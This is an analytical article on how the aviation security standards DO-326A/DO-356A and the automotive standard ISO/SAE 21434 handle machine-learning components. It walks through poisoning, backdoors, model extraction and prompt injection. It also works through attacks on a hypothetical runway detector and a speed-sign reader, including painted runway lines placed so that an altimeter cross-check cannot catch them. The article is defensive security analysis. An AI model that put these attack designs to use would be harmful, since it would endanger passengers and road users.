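# Aviation and automotive cybersecurity standards applied to machine-learning components: DO-326A and ISO/SAE 21434

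## The two standards, the rules behind them and what a machine-learning component adds

Aircraft makers follow the engineering standard DO-326A, and car makers follow ISO/SAE 21434, to keep attackers from endangering people through a vehicle's electronics. Both standards describe a process in which the developer works out what an attacker could do, judges how harmful and how easy each attack would be, adds protections, gathers evidence that they work, and monitors the vehicle once it is in service. The committees that wrote the standards had conventional electronics and hand-written software in mind. Aircraft and cars are now getting machine-learning components, which consist of a model trained on data and the software and hardware that run it. The model determines how the component behaves. How well the process works for these components depends first on what the standards cover and who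 enforces them.

### The aviation standards

The aviation documents are a set of three, and each has two numbers because two bodies publish it. RTCA, a US non-profit that writes technical standards for aviation, uses the prefix DO, and EUROCAE, its European counterpart, uses ED. Their security committees, SC-216 and WG-72, draft the texts together.

DO-326A/ED-202A, the *Airworthiness Security Process Specification* (2014), sets out what an applicant for certification must do and what evidence it must submit. DO-356A/ED-203A (2018) gives the methods for assessing risk and for choosing a security assurance level (SAL), which determines how rigorously the developer builds and checks a security measure. DO-355A/ED-204A (2020) covers what operators and maintainers do to keep the protections working once the aircraft is in service. All three address only intentional unauthorised electronic interaction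 (IUEI), which is roughly deliberate interference through an aircraft's data and interfaces. Their aim is airworthiness security, the protection of the aircraft's safety against that interference. Theft of passengers' card details falls under other rules.

DO-326B/ED-202B replaced the A edition in autumn 2024. The Aerospace Industries Association's *Civil Aviation Cyber Security Annual Report* (2024) gives the date as September, while Goebel's *New Publication* (2024), a post on the European regulator's community site, gives 17 October for the European text. The revision is modest. EUROCAE's *Airworthiness Security Process Specification* (2024) lists better discussions of the security process and change impact analysis, and a new questionnaire for judging whether a design change affects security. None of these changes concerns machine learning, but the questionnaire will matter to anyone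 who retrains a model, since new weights are a design change. The committees also planned a narrow update to DO-356A and a supplement with agreed answers to common questions, which suggests that applicants have interpreted the existing text differently.

### What gives the aviation standards force

Manufacturers must comply with certification rules. Following an RTCA or EUROCAE document is an optional way to do this that the authority has agreed in advance to accept.

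The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) added cybersecurity requirements to its certification specifications in July 2020. For large aeroplanes, CS 25.1319 requires the applicant to protect equipment, systems and networks against intentional unauthorised electronic interactions (IUEI) that could harm the aeroplane's safety. The applicant must also show that it has identified, assessed and where necessary mitigated the risks, and provide maintenance instructions that keep the protection in place. In the companion guidance, AMC 20-42, EASA recognises DO-326A and DO-356A as acceptable means of compliance, according to *Considering Security of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Essential in Aviation* (2024), a paper from the Aerospace Industries Association, the US manufacturers' trade body. An applicant may propose another means but must persuade EASA that it is as good.

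Part-IS, a separate set of European rules, applies to organisations rather than aircraft. It covers design and production companies, airlines, maintenance firms and airports, and became fully applicable on 22 February 2026. It could be more useful for learned components than rules for aircraft, because the servers on which a developer trains a model are not part of the aircraft.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has moved more slowly. It judged its ordinary rules inadequate for networked airliners, and since the Boeing 787 programme it has relied on special conditions, each written for one design with a novel feature. It issues one for cybersecurity for every new airliner project and every relevant modification. The FAA's *Equipment, Systems, and Network Information Security Protection* (2024) proposes a permanent rule to replace this practice and describes what the conditions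 have generally required. The applicant must isolate the aircraft's systems or protect them against unauthorised access from inside or outside, prevent inadvertent or malicious changes to anything needed for safe operation, and establish procedures that maintain the protection.

GAO's *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, describes how this works on a project. The applicant writes a risk assessment for the special condition, FAA engineers review the aircraft's architecture, and tests on a prototype show whether the mitigations work. The FAA accepts the RTCA documents as a means of compliance here too. Where safety depends on the airline's actions, the airline has to run a network security programme for the aircraft. GAO adds that there have been no reports of successful cyberattacks on avionics. Assessors therefore have no incident record from which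 to estimate how likely an attack is.

The permanent rule was still a proposal in mid-2026. Its expected publication date has slipped at least once. In December 2024 the Aerospace Industries Association expected it before the first quarter of 2026, but a year later its *2025 Civil Aviation Cyber Security Annual Report* (2025) gave the second half of 2026. Chemical Facility Security News' *Aircraft Cybersecurity Special Conditions* (2026), a specialist blog article, reported on 1 June 2026 that the FAA had not yet sent a final text to the White House budget office for approval. The article covered a new special condition for a Honeywell modification to the Boeing 757-200. On 16 July 2026, a GAO report still used the words "if finalized" about the rule. The delay probably changes little for applicants, since the FAA says the proposal mostly makes permanent what it has required since 2009.

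Cybersecurity rules for smaller aircraft vary by regulator and aircraft type. EASA has cybersecurity provisions for light aeroplanes and helicopters, while the FAA considers its general safety rules sufficient for them. The Aerospace Industries Association reports that under EASA's planned guidance, the simplest light aeroplanes, flown under visual flight rules, would not need to consider cyber threats. Electric air taxis are a plausible early home for learned functions, and a separate EUROCAE group has been adapting the airliner documents into a standard for them, ED-305. Some members of the main security committee have raised concerns about how that group tailors the objectives for the assurance levels.

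### The automotive standard and UN Regulation 155

ISO/SAE 21434 is titled *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering*. A subcommittee of the International Organization for Standardization and a committee of SAE International, the engineers' association, wrote it jointly and published the first edition in August 2021. It replaced an earlier SAE guidebook, J3061, and a second edition is planned.

ISO/SAE 21434 has fifteen clauses, eleven of which contain requirements. These cover the whole life of a vehicle, including cybersecurity management in the company and in each project, the division of work between customer and supplier, continuous monitoring for vulnerabilities, concept, development, validation, production, operation, and the end of support. The last clause contains the threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), a procedure for identifying what is worth protecting, assigning a risk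 value and deciding what to do about the risk. The standard doesn't prescribe any particular technology, so an engineer can apply the TARA to a neural network without changing the text.

Some of the scope limits in ISO/SAE 21434 matter more. The unit of analysis is the item, which is the component or set of components that implements one function at vehicle level, such as braking. The standard addresses a single item and leaves open how a manufacturer divides functions among items. A single perception network may serve emergency braking, lane keeping and speed-sign recognition, so it can be a component in three analyses and the main subject of none. The standard also applies only to series-production vehicles, not to prototypes, and it excludes systems external to the vehicle. A manufacturer may consider back-end servers, where data collection and training happen, but they are "not in the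 scope of this document". Clause 5 requires companies to manage tools that can influence an item's security, and one can read a training pipeline as such a tool, though the clause was plainly written with compilers and test equipment in mind.

Use of ISO/SAE 21434 is voluntary, as stated in its foreword. The legal pressure to use it comes from UN Regulation 155, which the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted in 2020. Under the regulation, a manufacturer first obtains a certificate, valid for up to three years, for its cybersecurity management system, meaning its organisation and procedures. It then applies for approval of each vehicle type and must show that it has assessed and treated the risks to that type. In the European Union, the regulation has applied to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. The regulation does not require ISO/SAE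 21434, but the UN's interpretation document points to the standard as a way to produce the evidence, and manufacturers commonly use it for this purpose.

Regulation 155, which is binding, covers some machines that the voluntary ISO/SAE 21434 leaves out. An annex to the regulation lists threats that a manufacturer must consider, starting with those involving back-end servers. However, the drafters were thinking of servers that communicate with vehicles on the road, not training clusters. The United States does not take part in this type-approval system. Manufacturers there certify their own vehicles, and federal cybersecurity guidance is voluntary.

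### Safety standards alongside

Besides security standards, which address deliberate attacks, a learned component has to satisfy standards that address failures without an attacker. DO-178C governs airborne software and requires more verification when an error would have worse consequences. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctioning car electronics. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction because the function is not good enough for the situation, as when low sun blinds a camera.

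ISO 21448 is the standard closest to machine learning, and the difference between a case it covers and one that ISO/SAE 21434 covers can be small. If a car misreads a speed sign because mud hides part of it, the case falls under ISO 21448, but if somebody painted over the same part on purpose, it is a security case. The model's error and the remedy may be the same in both cases, but different engineers will usually do the two analyses, using different methods to judge likelihood.

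### Where learned components are in use

Cars are well ahead of aircraft in using machine learning. Camera-based driver assistance has relied on neural networks for years, and robotaxi operators such as Waymo carry paying passengers in vehicles that depend on them. European Union rules also require every new car sold since July 2026 to have a system that warns a distracted driver. These systems typically use a camera and a trained model to track the driver's gaze. Some cars also use language models in their voice assistants, and Volkswagen began adding ChatGPT to its own in 2024.

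Most machine-learning work in aviation is still in trials or planning. Airbus showed automatic take-off and landing by image recognition on a test A350 in 2020, but airliners in service do not depend on learned models for critical control. In one paper, the Aerospace Industries Association lists prospects that include more autonomous flight operations, route planning, denser air traffic, remote runway inspection and maintenance, and notes that the FAA wants the first applications to be low-risk. Several of these would run on the ground, which is a problem because, according to the same paper, air traffic management software has a safety standard, DO-278A, but no security standard equivalent to the DO-326A set.

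### The parts of a machine-learning component

Take a camera function that recognises pedestrians. What ends up in the vehicle is a small part of what determined its behaviour.

| Part | What it is | Nearest counterpart in ordinary software |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Recorded examples, usually with labels, from which the model learns | No good one: the data act as specification and source code at once |
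| Training environment | Servers, scripts and libraries that turn the data into a model | Compiler and build server |
| Pre-trained parts | Layers or whole models from somebody else, which the developer adapts | Third-party library, but without readable source |
| Model file | The learned numbers (weights) and the structure that connects them | Compiled program or configuration data |
| Inference software | Code that feeds inputs to the model and passes on its outputs | The same thing |
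| Accelerator | The chip that does the model's arithmetic | Any processor |
| Sensors | Cameras, radar, lidar, microphones | The same devices, with less checking of what they deliver |

Existing security engineering applies to the inference software and the accelerator with little change. A buffer overflow in an image decoder is the same flaw whether or not the decoder feeds a machine-learning model. A developer can also sign the model file and have the vehicle check the signature at start-up, as with any other software.

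Aviation has a standard for qualifying development tools, DO-330, but the output of a training environment is harder to check than that of other tools. An engineer can compare a compiler's output with the source code, but nobody can say what the correct weights would have been, so the only check is to test how the finished model behaves. The Aerospace Industries Association, a trade body, warns against assuming that a nearly defect-free implementation of the model is enough, since the data and the environment are also sources of risk. In its view, existing aviation standards may help to secure the application on board but are insufficient for complete protection of the aircraft, and current guidance gives no protection against tampering with training data. The association's committee gave this opinion in February 2024 without a clause-by-clause analysis, but its members work for GE Aerospace,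 Boeing, Honeywell and Northrop Grumman and have to apply these standards in their jobs.

Conventional code that reads a temperature probe can reject values outside the physical range, but a model that reads images of a street has no such range to check against, because nearly any pattern of pixels could be a street. Anyone who can change the street can therefore choose part of the model's input without touching the vehicle.

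### Kinds of attack

The usual reference for attacks on trained models is the 2025 edition of the taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). For models that classify or predict, its main classes are evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks. For generative models, such as language models, it adds attacks that work through the prompt. It also separates attackers by what they know. A white-box attacker has the model itself, and a black-box attacker can only send it inputs and observe the outputs.

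An **evasion attack** alters an input, or the scene in front of the sensor, so that the model gives a wrong output, without changing the model itself. The attack enters through the sensors and exploits the decision rule encoded in the model file, so it can work even if the inference software has no bugs. A model's sensitivity to small changes in its input still counts as a weakness in the automotive vocabulary, because ISO/SAE define a weakness as a "defect or characteristic that can lead to undesirable behaviour".

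**Data poisoning** is the deliberate alteration of training data to change what a model learns. The attacker may want to worsen performance generally or cause errors on one kind of input. NIST also counts direct tampering with a model's parameters as poisoning, so the training environment and the model file are targets too. A **backdoor** is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, such as a particular sticker on a vehicle ahead. NIST treats planting one as a form of poisoning. A backdoor can enter through the training data, the training environment or a pre-trained part, and it is then stored in the model file. Ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal it, because the test data do not contain the trigger. A signature on the file does not help if the backdoor was already there when the developer signed it.

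**Model extraction** is the recovery of a model's parameters, or of a working copy, from queries, stored files or physical leakage such as the accelerator's power consumption. NIST classes it as a **privacy attack**, along with attempts to learn about the training data, such as whether it included a certain person's images or what those images looked like. Extraction affects vehicle safety indirectly, because an attacker with a copy has white-box access to the model and can develop an evasion attack where the manufacturer can't observe it. Theft of a trade secret alone falls outside the aviation rules and fits poorly into ISO/SAE 21434, where a damage scenario has to affect a road user.

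**Prompt injection** affects language models, which take instructions and data through the same channel, as text. An attacker can therefore place instructions in material that the model will process. For example, a voice assistant that reads out messages might follow instructions contained in one. Like evasion, the attack works through the model's input, but the damage it can do depends on what the inference software lets the model control. A subverted assistant that can open doors or change a route can do more harm than one that can only talk.

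Aviation papers do not yet use the NIST terms consistently. The Aerospace Industries Association uses "model logic threat" for extraction intended to influence later training, and "bias introduction" for an attack related to poisoning that skews a model's output without manipulating the whole model. Its third term, "model bypassing", has no close equivalent among the NIST classes. It describes an attacker creating conditions in which the system never calls the model. This is an attack on the surrounding software, and a conventional security analysis ought to find it.

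## How an aircraft security risk assessment treats a learned component

An aircraft security assessment starts from the safety engineers' list of things that can go wrong, and security engineers then work out which of them an attacker could cause. *Cybersecurity Requirements for Airborne Systems*, a guide from the engineering consultancy DMD Solutions, gives the two inputs as the failure conditions with their severities and the security scope, which describes what needs protection and what surrounds it. EASA's *AMC 20-42 Airworthiness information security risk assessment* (2020) sets out the steps that follow. The applicant identifies the assets and the attack paths to them, assesses the consequences for safety, and judges the level of threat given the existing protection. If a risk is unacceptable, the applicant adds protection and reassesses until every remaining risk is acceptable.

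EASA accepts the DO-326A process as a way to assess security risk. Applicants assess the whole aircraft and its individual systems, first in a preliminary form while the design can still change, then in a final form on the finished design.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Security scope | Architecture, interfaces, assumptions about airlines and airports | Assets, security perimeter, security environment |
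| Threat conditions | Assets, failure conditions from the safety assessment | Effects that an attacker could cause, each with a severity |
| Threat scenarios | Threat conditions, entry points, known vulnerabilities | Attack paths from an entry point to a threat condition |
| Security measures | Attack paths and severities | Protections, with requirements and an assurance level |
| Risk judgement | Severity, and how hard the attack still is | Acceptance, or another round of measures |
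| Evidence | Agreed plan, assessments, test results | Certification file, instructions for operators |

An engineer can apply all of these steps to a neural network, but some of them need facts about the network that the process gives the engineer no reason to collect.

### An illustrative runway detector

A hypothetical airliner has a camera-based runway detector. A neural network marks the corners of the runway in each image. Ordinary code combines the corners with the runway's true width, stored in an onboard database, to compute where the aircraft is relative to the touchdown point. The autopilot uses the result at airports without an instrument landing system, the radio beams that normally guide an automatic landing. Pilots can accept runway changes by data link, for instance when construction work moves the start of the usable runway. Maintenance staff install new versions of the network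 and the database through the aircraft's data loader. A supplier trained the network on images from test flights, a simulator and a purchased collection, starting from a network that another company had trained on everyday photographs.

If a runway is W metres wide and spans θ radians in the image, the aircraft is about W/θ metres away. The code computes the height from that distance and the camera's downward angle to the runway, so an error in the width changes the distance and the height in the same proportion. If the database gives 60 metres for a runway that is really 45 metres wide, the code will compute a height of 200 feet when the aircraft is at 150 feet.

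An attacker could cause errors of this kind by changing the database entry, the scene in front of the camera or what the network learned. The DO-326A process is much better suited to the attack on the database than to the other two.

### Scope and perimeter

The engineer first lists the assets. No Magic, a maker of systems-modelling software, describes these in its documentation as the logical and physical resources that contribute to the aircraft's airworthiness. The security perimeter is the notional boundary where control over security passes from one party to another, and the security environment is everything relevant outside it.

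For the runway detector, the assets include the model file, the database, the inference software and the connection to the autopilot. The entry points include the data loader, the maintenance port, the data link and the network the detector shares with other avionics. An engineer would make the same list for a conventional navigation computer, and the usual analysis of interfaces, loading and maintenance access applies unchanged.

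The known weaknesses in that analysis also apply to the detector. At a June 2025 meeting of the joint standards committee, Anup Raje of Honeywell said that the current documents do not address databases adequately (RTCA, 2025). Members also discussed cryptographic checks on loadable software and noted that, for older equipment without suitable hardware, the checks would have to be done off the aircraft. In September, a Delta presentation on data loaders led the committee to record two gaps in the requirements, which covered the path from supplier to airline well (RTCA, 2025). One gap was the path from airline to aircraft, and the other was data leaving the aircraft through the loader. Outgoing data matters more for a runway detector than for most avionics, because its developer will want in-service camera recordings to retrain the network.

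A conventional interface list would include the camera's connector and configuration port, but probably not the light that enters the lens. Leaving the light out removes evasion attacks from the assessment before anyone has analysed them. If the engineer includes it, the security environment has to describe what could appear around each runway and who could change it, which is a lot to establish for several hundred airports. At the June meeting, Boeing acknowledged that it had never validated many of the assumptions it made about operators during product development, though it was taking steps to correct this. Assumptions about runways are likely to be harder to validate, because manufacturers have contracts with airlines but usually not with the people who paint runways.

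The training data are even further removed from the assessment. Ministero della Difesa's *Cyber Security for Air Systems* (2020), an Italian military directive that adapts DO-326A, gives an example of a perimeter that includes the aircraft, its subsystems and the data-loading equipment but excludes supply chain management. Under that perimeter, the images used to train the detector are at most part of the environment. EASA allows the environment to include outside organisations and processes, but as assumptions, so an applicant could state that the supplier protects its training environment without examining the claim. EASA's steps don't require the information an engineer would need to examine it: where each batch of images and labels came from, who could have altered them, and who trained the original network.

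### Threat conditions and severity

A threat condition is the effect of an attack on the aircraft, and engineers can take most threat conditions from the safety assessment. EASA's *Impact of Security Measures on Safety*, a 2024 study by outside consultants that does not necessarily express the agency's views, describes safety and security causes as leading to the same failure condition and differing only in intent. Severity therefore depends on what the component's output does, whether a person wrote the calculation or a network learned it.

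The runway detector could stop giving guidance, in which case the crew would climb away and either try again or land elsewhere. It could also give wrong guidance, which the crew might or might not notice. Unnoticed wrong guidance close to the ground in poor visibility would plausibly be catastrophic, the highest rating on a scale that also includes minor, major and hazardous. The actual ratings would depend on the aircraft and on what other guidance the crew has.

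ASTM's *Standard Practice for Protection of Aircraft Systems from Intentional Unauthorized Electronic Interactions* (2023), the simplified method for small aeroplanes, concentrates on the upper end of that scale. It requires engineers to address threat conditions that can cause hazardous or catastrophic failures, including those that spread through connected systems. This would cover wrong guidance that goes unnoticed, but might not cover a simple loss of guidance.

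Copying the model file from a discarded unit gets no severity rating at this step, because the theft does not itself affect any aircraft and so there is no threat condition to rate. But the copy makes it much easier to design a scene that fools the detector. A careful engineer will therefore record the theft as a stage in an attack path, though one who works strictly down from the list of threat conditions may miss it.

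### Threat scenarios

A threat scenario describes how an attacker could produce a threat condition. Engineers often draw it as a tree, with the unwanted effect at the top and the ways to cause it underneath. For wrong guidance that goes unnoticed, the branches would include an altered database, a replaced model file, forged messages to the autopilot, a misleading scene and a network that learned the wrong thing.

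The first three branches are routine work. An engineer can follow a false database entry from the supplier's server to the airline's laptop, through the data loader and into the aircraft, and ask at each point what prevents it. For the misleading scene, the path is short but the weakness is hard to write down. A buffer overflow is in a particular line of code, whereas nobody can list the images that make a network produce wrong corners. The engineer needs a measurement of how far the corners move when the scene changes by a certain amount at the worst place an attacker could choose, but the process does not specify one.

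The engineer then has to estimate how hard each attack is. The Ministero della Difesa calls this the real issue with cyber threats, since an attack is an intentional act by someone who picks the time and the method. Its directive lists factors to weigh, including known vulnerabilities, the effectiveness of countermeasures, redundancy, the exposure of the access point, and the time and effort an attack would take. These factors give a fairly stable answer for the data loader, but not for false lines painted beside a runway. Two engineers could both follow the method and still disagree about the lines. One could rate the attack as hard because it requires access to the airfield and probably a copy of the network, while the other could rate it as easy because paint is cheap and the camera captures whatever is in view.

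The directive also gives a minimum list of attack types to use when no intelligence about attackers is available, including supply chain attacks, malware, data injection, modified firmware and misuse of communication links. Altered training images fit fairly easily under supply chain attacks, but a painted scene fits only if one reads "data injection" very broadly.

### Measures and the remaining risk

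Familiar measures protect the database and the model file, and they work the same way whether the file contains a map or a neural network. The aircraft checks each file's signature before accepting it, and only authorised staff can start a load. The security assurance level sets how rigorously the developer builds and tests these measures.

The natural measure against a misleading scene is to compare the detector's output with other instruments. Suppose someone paints a false edge line 15 metres outside the right-hand edge of the 45-metre runway and the network accepts it. The runway now looks 60 metres wide, so the code computes three-quarters of the true distance and height and places the centreline 7.5 metres too far to the right. At a true height of 200 feet, the detector will report 150 feet, but the radio altimeter measures height directly, so comparing the two readings will reveal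 the error.

An attacker who knows about this check can paint two lines, both 7.5 metres to the right of the real edges. If the network detects these instead of the real edges, the apparent width, distance and height are all correct, but the centreline is 7.5 metres off. The altimeter can't reveal this shift. Satellite positioning might, but only if its own error is small and the alarm threshold is tight. The engineer therefore has to assess the cross-check against an attacker who designs around it, even if it catches nearly every accidental error. Adding a second camera with the same network helps even less, because both cameras record the same lines.

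EASA's criterion for the end result in AMC 20-42 is that the system either has no identifiable vulnerabilities or has none that anyone can exploit to create a hazard or a failure with an unacceptable effect. An applicant probably cannot honestly claim that a present-day image network has no identifiable vulnerabilities, since researchers routinely find inputs that mislead such networks. The applicant must instead argue that the surrounding system keeps the network's errors from having an unacceptable effect, through cross-checks, the crew and limits on when the autopilot may use the detector. This argument is reasonable, and aviation has long relied on system architecture in this way. But the applicant then gets little credit for making the network itself harder to fool, because the process has no scale for recording that improvement.

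The acceptable level of risk also depends on the aircraft. In EASA's example, a threat condition with a major effect may be unacceptable on a large aeroplane, depending on the level of threat, while the same risk may be acceptable on a large helicopter. The same runway detector could therefore need an additional safeguard on the aeroplane but not on the helicopter.

Retraining also complicates the repeated rounds of assessment. Most of the earlier analysis still holds when an engineer adds a signature check to a conventional system. But retraining the runway detector on pictures of false lines may change every weight, and so change how the detector responds to scenes it previously handled correctly. Engineers then have to repeat tests they completed in the previous round.

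### The evidence for the authority

The applicant sets out the work in a Plan for Security Aspects of Certification, which the authority must agree to. According to Military Embedded Systems, a trade magazine, the authority may also require supporting documents such as the security scope, and the evidence includes the assurance levels and the results of checking the requirements. The applicant must also write instructions for keeping the protections effective in service. For the runway detector, these would cover the signing keys, access to the data loader and the reporting of odd behaviour.

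Regulators differ on what airlines must do with such instructions. According to minutes of a December 2025 committee meeting (RTCA, 2026), EASA regards the measures in the operators' standard as proposals that an airline applies only if the manufacturer requests them, while the FAA expects a completed checklist with an airline's first submission. A manufacturer that wants European airlines to protect the detector's camera recordings will therefore have to request it.

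The aircraft manufacturer writes the assessment and has the threat conditions, but often a supplier trained the network and has the training records. A supplier can get separate approval for its equipment, but EASA acknowledged at the December meeting that security measures in such equipment rarely earn credit, because many of the objectives apply to the whole aircraft. EASA invited industry to propose a better method. Until one exists, the manufacturer has to obtain evidence about the training data through its contract with the supplier, and has to know in advance what to request.

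The security case for a bought-in network is even weaker. EASA told the same meeting that guidance on commercial off-the-shelf products is critical because applicants now justify them in very different ways, such as by service history or by Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating product security. Service history is reasonable evidence for a processor used in millions of machines, but it is poor evidence that a network has no backdoor, since a backdoored network would behave normally for years if nobody showed it the trigger.

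### What counts as an electronic interaction

This work applies only to intentional unauthorised electronic interaction (IUEI), so the definition determines which attacks an applicant must consider. The scope text of DO-356A, RTCA's *Airworthiness Security Methods and Considerations* (2018), describes an event that could affect the aircraft because of a person's "unauthorized" action on information or on the interfaces of aircraft systems. The action can be anything from gaining access or revealing data to blocking, changing or destroying it. What follows from malware or forged data also counts, as does any effect that an outside system has on the aircraft's own systems. The definition leaves out "physical attacks or electromagnetic disturbance".

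The wording in ED-202A, the European equivalent of DO-326A, differs slightly. As the Ministero della Difesa reproduces it, the note on what the term includes mentions malware but not forged data, and the exclusion is for "electromagnetic jamming", which is narrower than disturbance. These exclusions are choices about scope, and the Italian directive adds intentional electromagnetic interference to its analysis. However, it describes precise attacks of this kind on a flying aircraft as more feasible in a laboratory than in practice.

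Suppose someone spoofs a data link by transmitting a false message that moves the start of the runway by 300 metres, and the crew accepts it. This attack is in scope because the message is forged data and enters through an aircraft interface that the sender has no right to use. The best argument for excluding it is that it arrives by radio and so counts as electromagnetic disturbance. But "disturbance", read alongside "jamming" in the older text, most naturally means energy that disrupts the equipment, and here the receiver works perfectly and delivers a false message. The argument is stronger for satellite navigation, where a spoofer may first have to overpower the genuine signal. Even then, the harm comes from the false position, so the applicant should include the attack in the assessment.

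Markings that an attacker paints beside a runway are out of scope on the ordinary reading. Painting is a physical act that gives nobody access to a system, and the camera works as its designers intended when it records the markings. The phrase "electronic interaction" also fits painting badly.

The contrary reading, which treats the camera lens as an interface that the attacker is using without permission, is more plausible than it first appears. DO-356A refers readers who are concerned with physical attacks to the international rules on aviation security, which cover matters such as fences, guards and bombs. The drafters presumably had damage to the aircraft in mind, and paint on the ground does no such damage. It affects the flight only because the detector converts it into data, so one could call an image of a false runway forged data.

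The ordinary reading probably prevails, since an applicant can point to an explicit exclusion and the other side has to interpret two terms more broadly than usual. However, RTCA notes in the same scope text that existing safety processes have not had to consider intentional disruption. If security engineers exclude the painted lines as physical and safety engineers consider only accidental markings, neither group analyses a deliberate pattern. An authority could require that analysis on a particular project, and a cautious applicant would offer it without being asked.

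Suppose an intruder changes the labels on some of the supplier's training images years before certification, so that the network misplaces the runway whenever a certain pattern is visible. The definition appears to cover this, because the intruder modified information without authorisation, the modification can affect the aircraft, and the text sets no time limit. Malware planted in the source code years earlier would surely count, and the altered labels differ from it mainly in form.

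However, one can argue that "information" means the aircraft's information, and that when the intruder acted, the aircraft did not yet exist and the pictures were on a company's server. On that reading, the organisation is responsible for protecting the server under Part-IS, the European rules on companies' information security. The word "unauthorized" is also hard to apply. A labelling contractor who deliberately mislabels images had permission to edit them, and a member of the public can upload a misleading picture to an open collection without breaking into any system.

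The definition still covers the intruder's case because it includes the consequences of an act as well as the act itself. But the procedure fails because an engineer who starts at the aircraft's perimeter and works through its interfaces will find a signed model file arriving through a protected loader, and will have no reason to examine what happened to the file before then.

### The industry's warning and the 2026 clarifications

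The cybersecurity subcommittee of the Aerospace Industries Association had already warned in February 2024 that existing standards were not enough for full protection. It named four threats that current guidance leaves open, though for the runway detector they are not equally new. The altered labels are an example of data poisoning. Bias introduction could mean a skewed selection of images that makes the network place every runway slightly too near. A model logic threat would be someone reading the weights out of a stolen unit to influence the next round of training. Model bypassing could be a false message that an instrument landing system is available, so that the autopilot never calls the detector. The ordinary DO-326A process should find model bypassing, but it has much less to offer on poisoning and bias, where the subcommittee's warning is most justified.

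The committee wanted SAE G-34 and EUROCAE WG-114, the groups drafting the first certification standard for machine learning, to include security from the first edition. It warned that applicants might otherwise be unable to show compliance, and authorities could not then approve their products. It also wanted the guidance to cover tasks that people now perform, where assurance comes from a person's training and licence and there may be no certified software for a model to replace.

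In 2026, the security committee published clarifications on DO-356A in EUROCAE's ER-042, *Discussions related to Aeronautical Information System Security (AISS) Standards*. The report contains short answers to questions from industry and a chapter of longer discussion papers. Its text is identical to RTCA's RR-003, according to a post on EASA's community site (Papageorgiou, 2026).

EUROCAE's description of the chapters does not mention machine learning. The committee's 2025 minutes list the subjects that occupied the drafters, including previously certified equipment, loadable software, security logging and how security assurance levels relate to those for safety, but not machine learning. The drafting group was aware of the topic, since Stefan Schwindt of GE Aerospace, who chaired the association's subcommittee in 2024, became one of its co-leaders in June 2025. It probably left machine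 learning out because it had enough to do with existing questions. ER-042 could not have added a requirement in any case, because EUROCAE states that the report's answers do not affect compliance.

The next opportunity is DO-356B. In September 2025 the committee decided to make it a full revision instead of the planned minor change, with completion due in December 2028 and publication in March 2029 (meeting minutes, RTCA, 2025). The agenda for the June 2026 meeting included work on the revision (RTCA, 2026). EASA may act sooner. It told the committee in December 2025 that its proposed rules on AI did not cover cybersecurity, but that it was considering security activities for training data.

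### Applications on the ground

The association also complained that ground software had no security standard equivalent to the DO-326A set. It expected the standards then in preparation to help organisations comply with Part-IS, but not to cover the development of individual applications.

That is still largely true, though less so in Europe. A list of European standards from EUROCAE includes entries on security policy and risk management for air traffic management and on information security in aviation organisations. EUROCAE also has ED-205, a process standard for the security certification or declaration of ground systems for air traffic management, which the association's paper does not discuss. AMC 20-42 also covers equipment that provides air service information if a national regulation requires that equipment to be certified. Developers of certified ground systems therefore have guidance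 to follow, but the developer of a single learned application, such as a tool that plans maintenance or inspects runway photographs, still lacks a counterpart to DO-356A. The joint committee's work in 2025 and 2026 concerned organisations, incident handling, airline operations and the aircraft documents.

If an airport ran the same runway-recognition network on a server to warn controllers of blocked runways, an attacker who suppressed a warning could endanger a landing aircraft. DO-356A includes the effects of external systems on aircraft systems, but in this case the false information would reach the crew as a controller's spoken clearance over the radio, not through an aircraft system. The aircraft manufacturer's assessment would not normally extend to the airport's server.

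## How an automotive threat analysis rates attacks on a learned component

The threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) in ISO/SAE 21434 starts from things worth protecting, whereas an aircraft assessment starts from failures that safety engineers have already listed. The analyst defines the item, lists its assets and the damage that would result from compromising them, works out how an attacker could compromise them, and rates the severity of the damage and the ease of the attack. These ratings are combined into a risk value from 1 to 5, and the manufacturer decides how to treat the risk. A neural network fits this procedure fairly well until the analyst rates how easy an attack is. At that step, the standard's example methods can give the same sticker on the same road sign a risk value of 2, 3, 4 or 5.

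### The item and its assets

A hypothetical car has a camera behind the windscreen. A neural network reads speed-limit signs in the images, and ordinary code sends the limit to the cruise control, which sets it as the target speed without the driver's confirmation. A supplier trained the network on labelled pictures of roads, and the car maker sends new weights to the car over the air. An attacker puts a printed sticker on a 30 km/h sign so that the network reads it as 80 km/h.

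The item definition determines what the rest of the analysis covers. Abouelnaga and Jakobs (2023), in *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems*, list its contents as the item's boundary, its functions, a preliminary architecture and the security assumptions. Here the camera, the network and the code are inside the boundary, and the sign is outside it. If an analyst lists "road signs are genuine" as an assumption, the analysis will leave out the sticker. The functions also matter, because a misread limit would do much less harm if the car only displayed it on the dashboard, where the driver could ignore it.

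The next step is to list the assets. According to *Risk Assessment Graphs* (Unger, Arzoglou and colleagues, 2023), the standard defines an asset as an object that has value or contributes to value. A model's weights and training data both meet that definition. Each asset has properties to protect, normally confidentiality, integrity and availability. A damage scenario describes what happens to a road user if one of these properties is lost.

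For the sign recogniser, the first asset is the recognised speed limit, which goes to the cruise control. If this value loses its integrity, the car may drive at 80 km/h through a 30 km/h street and hit a pedestrian. Altered weights or training labels can cause the same collision, but in every car that runs the model, not only those that pass one sign. The training pictures may show faces and number plates, so a leak would be a privacy matter. Copying the model file harms no road user directly, but the analyst should record the theft as a step towards another attack, as with the runway detector's weights.

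An analyst who knows machine learning could write this list in an afternoon, but other analysts would not arrive at it from the usual examples of assets. Abouelnaga and Jakobs list control units, sensors, actuators, applications and communication data. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists control units, communication interfaces and sensitive data. An analyst can classify weights as "data" or "applications", but only after thinking to include them.

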